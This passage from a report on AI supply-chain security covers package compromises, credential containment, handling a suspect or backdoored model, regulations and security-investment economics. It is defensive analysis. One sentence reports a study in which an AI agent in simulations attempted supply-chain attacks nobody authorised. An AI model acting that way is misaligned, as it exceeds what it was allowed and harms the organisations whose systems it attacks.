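A second scanner of the same quality, applied only to the flagged artefacts, would have almost as large an effect. About 47% of the remaining alerts would be real, but the chance of catching the malicious artefact would fall from 95% to 90%. This assumes that the two scanners' errors are unrelated. In practice, scanners often misclassify the same unusual code, so the gain would usually be smaller.

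A rate of one malicious project in 10,000 is probably too low for brand-new PyPI projects. People now create about 270,000 a year. If each of the 2,000 reports in 2025 had correctly identified a different new project, about one in 140 would have been malicious, and about 40% of the scanner's alerts would be real. Hijacked releases of established packages are much rarer, but they are the ones that reach companies through routine updates.

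Even at 0.94%, the scanner is worth having. If the chatbot company takes in 10,000 new package versions a year, it gets about two alerts a week, which take about 50 hours a year to review at half an hour each. The company should hold back a flagged update until someone has looked at it, but it would be foolish to replace its credentials and shut down its gateway at every alert.

### Limiting what a bad component can reach

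The company has to set up most containment in advance, since malware can finish stealing before anyone reads an alert.

Isolation starts with running each component separately, for example by keeping the gateway on a machine that has no route to the order database. After an attack, it means disconnecting the infected machine but preferably leaving it on, because its memory may hold evidence. In an advisory on the March LiteLLM release, Openwall (2026) told users to isolate the affected environment and check it for unexpected changes and network traffic.

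The order of containment steps can matter. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes the TanStack malware as able to wipe data when a victim revoked a stolen token. Victims therefore had reason to isolate infected machines and stop the malware before revoking anything.

Suppliers also have to isolate their systems. Wang recounts that in October, LiteLLM locked its public registries so that nobody could publish more images. It then removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker hadn't touched. Removing almost everyone stops nearly all development, but LiteLLM didn't yet know which other accounts were safe.

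A firewall can enforce the list of normal addresses by letting the gateway connect only to its model providers and a few other services. In October, such a firewall would have stopped the malware from sending credentials to the lookalike domain and from fetching more code, even if nobody had known the malware was there. An attacker might then send data through a permitted service, such as GitHub, so the list should be short. These restrictions are practical for a gateway but hard to apply to a developer's laptop, which needs most of the web.

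Least privilege means giving each component only the access its job requires, as with the courier key that can only look up parcels. Giving each component its own key also makes revocation easier, because replacing one key doesn't interrupt the other components.

*How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) recommends "bounded deployment" for AI agents, which choose their own actions. This means narrow permissions, controlled access to tools, isolation, a way to undo actions, and human approval at certain steps. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent in simulations sometimes attempted supply chain attacks that nobody had authorised, which is another reason for such limits.

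### Stolen credentials outlast the package

Removing a malicious package stops new infections but does not stop attackers from using credentials the malware has already copied, because a cloud provider accepts a valid key from anyone who has it. In October, the first reported attempts to use stolen Amazon credentials came at around 16:10 UTC, almost two hours after the last malicious container images were removed.

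Attackers can also use stolen credentials to launch further attacks, as when the compromise of Trivy led to the March attack on LiteLLM and the attack on telnyx.

Short-lived credentials limit this damage. Suppose the chatbot company's gateway had used Amazon credentials that expired after an hour. If the October malware had stolen one as soon as the release came out at 11:40, that credential would have expired by 12:40, three and a half hours before the first reported misuse. Even one stolen at 14:20, when the last images came down, would have expired by 15:20. But the attacker could have used a stolen credential sooner, and perhaps did in cases that nobody reported.

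The backdoor weakens this protection because it repeated the theft every hour and could have collected a fresh credential each time. If the timing of thefts and renewals was unrelated, the attacker would have held a working credential about half the time with one-hour credentials, or about an eighth of the time with 15-minute ones. The backdoor could also download and run new code, which could have used the current credential from inside the infected machine. Expiry protects a company well against a single theft, but an installed backdoor also has to be cut off or removed.

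Revocation makes a credential useless before it expires, but it is difficult to know which ones to revoke. Martin reports that LiteLLM told affected users to change every password and access key the infected computer could reach, including those that had nothing to do with LiteLLM. A bill of materials doesn't list these, so a company needs a separate record of which credentials are on which machines. It should create the new credentials on a clean machine, or the backdoor may steal them too. It should then confirm that the old ones no longer work, and search its logs for users or keys that the thief created, because those remain after the stolen key is revoked.

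Rolling back to a known good version also takes more than one command. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* advises users to delete the malicious files before they reinstall version 1.106.2. The malware ran whenever Python started, and Python's package installer is a Python program, so using it before deleting the files would have run the malware again. Rebuilding the machine from an image made before the attack is safer, since the backdoor may have installed other things.

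The company also needs to know exactly what it was running before. PyPI warns that pip freeze, a common command for listing installed packages, records only names and versions. A proper lock file also contains hashes, so the company can check that it is restoring the same files. LiteLLM pointed the "latest" tag for its container images back to a clean version, but a machine that had already downloaded the bad image would have kept running it until somebody replaced it. Returning to an older version can also reopen flaws that the newer one had fixed.

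### OpenAI's response to the TanStack compromise

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the malicious packages appeared, shows how much work two infected machines can cause. The malware reached two employees' devices and, through them, a limited set of internal source code repositories, from which it stole some credentials. OpenAI reports no evidence that the attacker reached customer data or production systems, altered the company's software, or misused the stolen credentials.

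OpenAI isolated the affected systems and accounts, ended users' sessions, and replaced all credentials across the affected repositories. It also temporarily restricted code deployment and hired an outside forensics firm.

The hardest part concerned code-signing certificates, which computers use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. The affected repositories contained certificates for its Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps. A thief with the macOS certificate might have been able to make a fake ChatGPT app that appeared genuine. OpenAI therefore re-signed its apps with new certificates and told all macOS users to update by 12 June 2026. Users of the Windows and iOS apps didn't have to act, and nobody had to change a password or API key.

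OpenAI didn't revoke the old macOS certificate at once, because macOS might then have blocked people from installing its genuine apps or opening them for the first time. It set the revocation for 12 June, 30 days after the statement, and arranged to block new notarisations in the meantime. Notarisation is Apple's automatic check of an app before distribution, and macOS by default blocks apps that lack it. A fake app could therefore have run only if a user deliberately overrode the block. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse. The delay looks reasonable, but it depended on Apple's notarisation check, and most stolen keys have no second control like this to limit their misuse.

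After the axios attack in March, OpenAI had begun to introduce a waiting period for new packages, but the two devices didn't have the new settings yet when the later attack came. OpenAI believes those settings would have prevented the download.

The statement is OpenAI's own account and doesn't include the supporting logs. Grafana Labs, where the same attack led to a ransom demand, completed its internal investigation on 27 May and gave Mandiant access to its logs for an independent audit. OpenAI and Grafana Labs both concluded that the attacker had not reached customers' systems. An article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) points out that a supplier can describe only what happened in its own environment. A customer that had installed the TanStack packages itself would still have had to search its own machines.

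### When the suspect component is a model

If the chatbot company suspects its model weights are compromised, it can easily withdraw them by stopping the inference engine from loading them and sending customers to a substitute model or a human. Weights do nothing unless a program runs them, so they can't leave a process behind on the machine as the LiteLLM malware did. But if the model could call tools, it may have used them to copy keys or plant files, so the company has to check for that as it would after any other compromise. It should also keep a copy of the weights and their hash, since investigators will need them. A company that rents its model can only stop sending requests and ask the provider which version it was using.

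Replacing a compromised model is harder than replacing a compromised software package because the previous version may be compromised too. If poisoned data entered the training set two years ago, every version since may have the same backdoor, and so may other models built on the same base. A model from a different developer is a safer substitute, although it will answer differently and need its own prompts and tests. The company should choose and test one in advance, as it would to prepare for an outage.

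The company then has to trace what the suspect model produced. An answer about a return is soon forgotten, but refunds, code and help page entries remain after the model is removed. Suppose the model handled 60,000 conversations over 60 days, and 2,000 of them led to refunds. If the log records the model version and tool calls for each conversation, staff can find those 2,000 refunds and review them first. Without these records, they would have to read all 60,000 conversations or guess which ones to check.

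Derived models come last and may take longest. If the company kept records, it can list the models it fine-tuned, merged or compressed from the suspect weights. It may also have trained another model on the suspect model's answers, and that model could have learned some of the bad behaviour. The two models share no weights and no file hash connects them, so only a record of where the training examples came from would reveal the link. If the company has published any of these models, it also has to warn the people who downloaded them, but a public hub may not be able to identify those people.

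## How frameworks, laws and budgets divide effort between prevention and response

Most official guidance on AI supply chains concentrates on prevention. It could sensibly concentrate on detection and containment, because no preventive control stops every compromise.

### What official guidance emphasises

Response and recovery follow prevention and detection. Response cuts off and removes a bad component, and recovery restores normal service. Containment, which includes access limits, is hard to classify because a company sets up most of it before an attack but benefits from it afterwards. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security goals that many organisations follow, puts access limits under protection. The counts below also treat them as prevention, so they somewhat overstate prevention's share.

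The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) pairs 36 threats with remedies. For 35, at least one remedy is preventive, most often a provenance record, a signature or an access control. Seven threats have a remedy that involves monitoring or anomaly detection. Only four have one that helps after something has gone wrong, such as a fallback for a compromised outside service. The coalition also recommends response plans for model tampering and continuity plans for disruptions, but gives few details of either.

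The joint guidance of March 2026 that NCSC New Zealand helped to produce also emphasises prevention over response. It is an Australian publication, endorsed by seven other agencies including the NSA, which lists it in *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*. Of its 19 headed mitigations for data and models, thirteen are preventive, five help with detection, and one, disguising sensitive training data, limits the harm if somebody extracts the data. None deals with response, although the guidance includes a one-line instruction elsewhere for organisations to keep an incident response plan for their AI supply chain. The section containing that line was new in March, as were the sections on quarantining outside data and testing a model's performance, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

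For training data, the guidance favours prevention on the grounds that it is often more effective than detection. This is sound advice because once a model has learned from poisoned data, available scanners may not detect the problem, and the developer may have to retrain the model.

NIST's guidance is more balanced. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, applies the framework to AI. Its table of protective measures takes up about 15 pages, while the tables for detection, response and recovery take up 22 in total. Another 35 pages cover governance and identifying risks.

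| Guidance | What the count measures | Prevention | Detection | Response and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Threats with such a remedy, out of 36 | 35 | 7 | 4 |
| Joint guidance of March 2026 | Headed mitigations, out of 19 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| NIST draft profile | Pages, leaving out governance and identification | 15 | 8 | 14 |

These counts are rough. Treating scans and audits as detection would nearly double the Coalition's figure of seven. NIST's page counts partly reflect how many goals the underlying framework has in each group. The framework's ten supply chain goals all come under governance, and only one covers including suppliers in incident planning, response and recovery.

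NIST's work on response is also unfinished. The project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists no later draft and describes NIST as still reviewing comments. (NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI.) In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin from November, lists updating the agency's general incident response guidelines as future work. It also lists the need to clarify who does what when a model's developer, deployer and user are different parties.

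### What would have helped against three real attacks

Emphasizing prevention would be reasonable if preventive controls were what mattered in past attacks. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) examined three cases in which attackers got in by different routes. In SolarWinds, they corrupted the build. In Log4j, they exploited an accidental flaw in a widely used Java logging library. In XZ Utils, they gained the trust of an overworked maintainer.

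The researchers collected 106 reports on the three cases and extracted each step the attackers took. They matched the steps to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and found 114 different techniques, 12 of which appeared in all three cases. They then worked out which defensive tasks counter which techniques, using an existing list of 73 tasks that combines ten security frameworks, including SLSA and two from NIST.

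That gave 14,819 possible pairs of technique and task, too many to judge one at a time. The researchers therefore generated candidate pairs in four ways: from existing links between frameworks, from a language model's judgements, from the mitigations that ATT&CK itself lists, and from the advice in the 106 reports. They kept the 235 pairs that at least three of the four methods produced. Each task then got a score:

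score = number of the three attacks it helps against × number of techniques it counters.

Multi-factor authentication, for example, helps against two of the attacks and counters two techniques, so it scores 4. The top five tasks score far higher.

| Task | Score | Main effect on a supply chain attack |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control, which gives people and programs only the access their role needs | 90 | Containment |
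| System monitoring | 87 | Detection |
| Boundary protection, such as firewalls | 75 | Containment |
| Monitoring changes to configuration settings | 33 | Detection |
| Scanning tools in every environment, from development to deployment | 27 | Detection |

All five measures mainly detect or contain a compromise, although firewalls and access control also keep some intruders out. Most companies would need these ordinary security measures even if they wrote all their own software. In the LiteLLM compromise of October 2026, for example, narrower access for the company's coding agents would have kept the attacker from reaching the owner's token.

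However, the scoring method favours such measures. The SolarWinds attackers used 94 techniques, many of them once inside customers' networks. A control that kept them out of the build platform would have made all the later steps impossible, but its score reflects only the techniques it counters directly. Access control and monitoring counter many techniques at many stages, so they rank high even if each of those techniques would have done little damage. The ranking therefore measures how widely a task applies, and Hamer and colleagues leave how well each task works to future research. None of their three cases involved an AI model.

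The findings about gaps are based on the share of helpful tasks that each framework includes, so they don't depend on the scores. SLSA, a framework about builds, includes only 7% to 9%, depending on the attack. NIST's guide to supply chain risk includes the most, at 68% to 71%. All ten frameworks together include 90% to 92%, so an organisation that adopted every task in them would still lack some that would have helped.

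All ten frameworks omit three tasks. The first is the fifth-ranked task, scanning tools in every environment. The second is support for the open-source projects an organisation depends on, through donations, paid staff or regular audits. XZ Utils shows why this matters, because the attackers' accomplices spent months pressing its lone maintainer to accept help. The third is arranging partnerships in advance so that organisations can share information and help one another during an incident.

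The frameworks also cover software updates but do not mention staged adoption, in which an organisation installs a new version on a few systems first. Some Linux distributions did this with XZ Utils, which reduced the number of systems that received the backdoor. Waiting before installing a new version can likewise limit exposure.

For each of the three attacks, only 32% to 42% of the 73 tasks counter a technique the attackers used. Some of the other tasks, such as setting policy, support the technical work. But a company that divided its budget evenly among all 73 would spend a good deal on tasks that would have made little difference against these attacks.

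### What the law requires

Two EU laws could require a report about a compromised package. One of them, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. Severe incidents include those that could lead to malicious code running on a user's systems. The manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice. It must also inform affected users.

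The malicious LiteLLM release of October came out 40 days after this duty began. It is the kind of event the act describes, but it is unclear whether the act applied to it. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business, and LiteLLM has paying customers but published the malicious version on free public registries. The act clearly covers a product that contains a model, but it may not cover a file of model weights on its own, because it defines software as computer code.

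The act's preventive duties start later, on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to check the third-party components they use, keep a bill of materials that covers at least the direct dependencies, and supply security updates. EU law therefore requires manufacturers to report such incidents 15 months before it requires most of the work that might prevent them.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025. It covers prevention and response more evenly, with separate articles on identification, protection, detection, response and recovery, and backup. A firm must report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. This applies whatever the cause, so a malicious package or a tampered model counts if the effects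 are serious enough. DORA also requires firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, include certain terms in supplier contracts, and plan how to leave a supplier that supports a critical function.

The American state laws cover severe AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other kinds of incident involve catastrophic harm, loss of control over a model, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the law would not require the developer to report it.

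SB 53 does include a preventive duty. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against theft and alteration.

New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports a shorter deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits start in 2028.

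| Law | Who must act | Compromised package | Tampered or stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | Report if malicious code could reach users | Report if the model is part of a product; unclear for weights alone |
| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | Report if the effects are major | Report if the effects are major |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Only if it causes a critical safety incident | Only if someone is killed or injured, or the incident qualifies in another way |
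| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Aimed at severe AI incidents | Aimed at severe AI incidents, with yearly audits from 2028 |

The chatbot company falls outside all five laws because it runs a chatbot on its own website and sells no software, is not a financial firm, and doesn't train frontier models. If a compromised package leaked its customers' personal data, it might have to report the leak under data protection law, but that duty would apply whatever the cause. Its suppliers may have duties under the five laws. A report 24 hours after discovery, like notice under a contract, would come too late to prevent much of the theft, but it could help authorities warn other companies.

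### How much prevention is worth buying

Since the law leaves the chatbot company free to divide its own budget, it needs some way to decide. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, proposed a simple model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Let L be the loss from a breach, z the amount spent on prevention, and S(z) the chance of a breach after that spending. The company chooses z to minimise its total expected cost:

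C(z) = z + S(z)·L.

It should keep spending as long as each extra dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. One of the curves that Gordon and Loeb considered is

S(z) = v/(αz + 1),

where v is the chance of a breach with no spending and α measures how much protection each dollar buys. Suppose v is 0.4, α is 0.00001 per dollar and L is $10 million. The first $100,000 then halves the chance of a breach from 40% to 20%, but the second reduces it only to 13.3%. The cost is lowest where

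(αz + 1)² = αvL = 40,

which gives z of about $532,000 and leaves a 6.3% chance of a breach.

Spending much more on prevention would waste money. Lowering the chance to 1% would cost $3.9 million. With the remaining expected loss of $100,000, the total would be $4 million, the same amount the company would expect to lose if it spent nothing. In this model, a company that chooses its budget well deliberately accepts some risk.

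Now suppose that containment halves the loss from a breach to $5 million. The table leaves out the cost of the containment itself.

| | Best preventive spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 40% | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Containment only | $0 | 40% | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Prevention only | $532,000 | 6.3% | $632,000 | $1,165,000 |
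| Both | $347,000 | 8.9% | $447,000 | $794,000 |

Containment lowers total cost by about $370,000 for a company that already spends the best amount on prevention, so the company should pay no more than that for it. The same containment would be worth $2 million to a company with no prevention. The value of prevention or containment therefore depends on how much of the other the company already has.

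A company can choose its next purchase by comparing how much each option would reduce its expected loss. For example, a company that has spent $400,000 on prevention might have an 8% chance of a breach and an expected loss of $800,000. Another $100,000 of prevention would reduce the expected loss to $667,000, while $100,000 of containment that halved the loss from a breach would reduce it to $400,000. In this example, a company that has spent only on prevention should buy containment next.

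All these results depend on v and α, which no company can measure well. If α were half as large, the best preventive spending without containment would be about $694,000, and the remaining chance of a breach would be 8.9%.

### When the 37% limit fails

Gordon and Loeb found that, for the kinds of curve they studied, the best preventive spending never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss without protection. In the example, that limit is $1.47 million, and the best spending is well below it. They suggested the limit might hold for every reasonable curve, and people often quote it as a general rule.

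In *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Jan Willemson disproved the conjecture that the best spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. He gave an example in which it reaches 50%, and showed that the share can come arbitrarily close to 100% if the model's assumptions are slightly relaxed. Kjell Hausken also found exceptions that year, including cases where early spending reduces risk only a little and later spending reduces it more.

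A simple curve shows how the limit can fail. Suppose that

S(z) = v(1 − z/b)²

until spending reaches b, where the chance of a breach becomes zero. If b equals the expected loss of $4 million, the cost is lowest at z = $2 million, or 50% of that loss. Here, prevention goes on paying well for much longer than on the earlier curve.

Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the 37% limit does hold if the logarithm of S is a convex function of z. This means that each extra dollar removes a smaller percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. The argument is short. At the best spending level z, the slope of S is −1/L, so the slope of ln S is −1/(S·L). A convex curve never falls below its tangent, and comparing the curve with the tangent at zero spending gives

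ln v ≥ ln S + z/(S·L).

If u = z/(S·L), then S ≤ v·e^(−u), so z = u·S·L ≤ u·e^(−u)·vL. Since u·e^(−u) is at most 1/e, z is at most vL/e.

Some supply chain controls probably don't meet this condition. A company that moves half of its build steps to isolated machines may gain little if an attacker can still use the other half. Most of the benefit may come only when the move is complete, and a manager who capped spending at 37% of the expected loss could abandon the project just before then.

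### The case for putting prevention first

Critics of a focus on response worry that it gives suppliers an excuse for weak prevention. The model partly supports this concern. When containment halves the loss, the best preventive spending falls by $185,000 and the chance of a breach rises from 6.3% to 8.9%. The company still benefits, but only because L excludes losses to anyone else.

Suppose a breach at a supplier costs the supplier $10 million and its customers another $10 million. The supplier still minimises its own costs by spending $532,000 on prevention. Minimising everyone's combined cost would take about $794,000, which would reduce the chance of a breach to 4.5%. If quick clean-up reduces only the supplier's share of the loss, the supplier has a reason to spend even less on prevention, while its customers remain just as exposed. Liability for customers' losses would correct this,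 but suppliers usually cap it in their contracts.

A fast response can also draw attention away from a long-standing failure in prevention. PyPI froze LiteLLM's October release within two hours, but revoking the leaked master key in May would have taken far less work than replacing credentials at every affected customer.

Irreversible harm is a stronger reason to put prevention first. A company can replace a stolen password, but it can't disable a stolen copy of a model's weights. The thief can run the model, remove its safety training and pass it on. The company can't recall leaked personal data either. Suppose $8 million of the $10 million loss is irreversible, and containment halves only the other $2 million. The total expected cost then falls by about $65,000, compared with $370,000 when containment halves the whole loss. The best level of preventive spending is then $500,000, close to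 the original level.

Even for weights, some containment helps if it is in place before the theft. Weight files are large, so a limit on outgoing traffic can slow a theft enough for someone to notice it. At a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying 500 gigabytes of weights would take 50 days. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. Such limits don't help once the copy is complete, and someone has to watch the traffic for them to work.

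The chatbot company has no secret weights to lose, because anyone can download its model. Most of what an attacker could take through its gateway is replaceable, so spending caps, short-lived keys and a tested way to roll back are good value. But customers' names, addresses and order histories can't be made private again once they are stolen, so isolating them from the gateway matters most.
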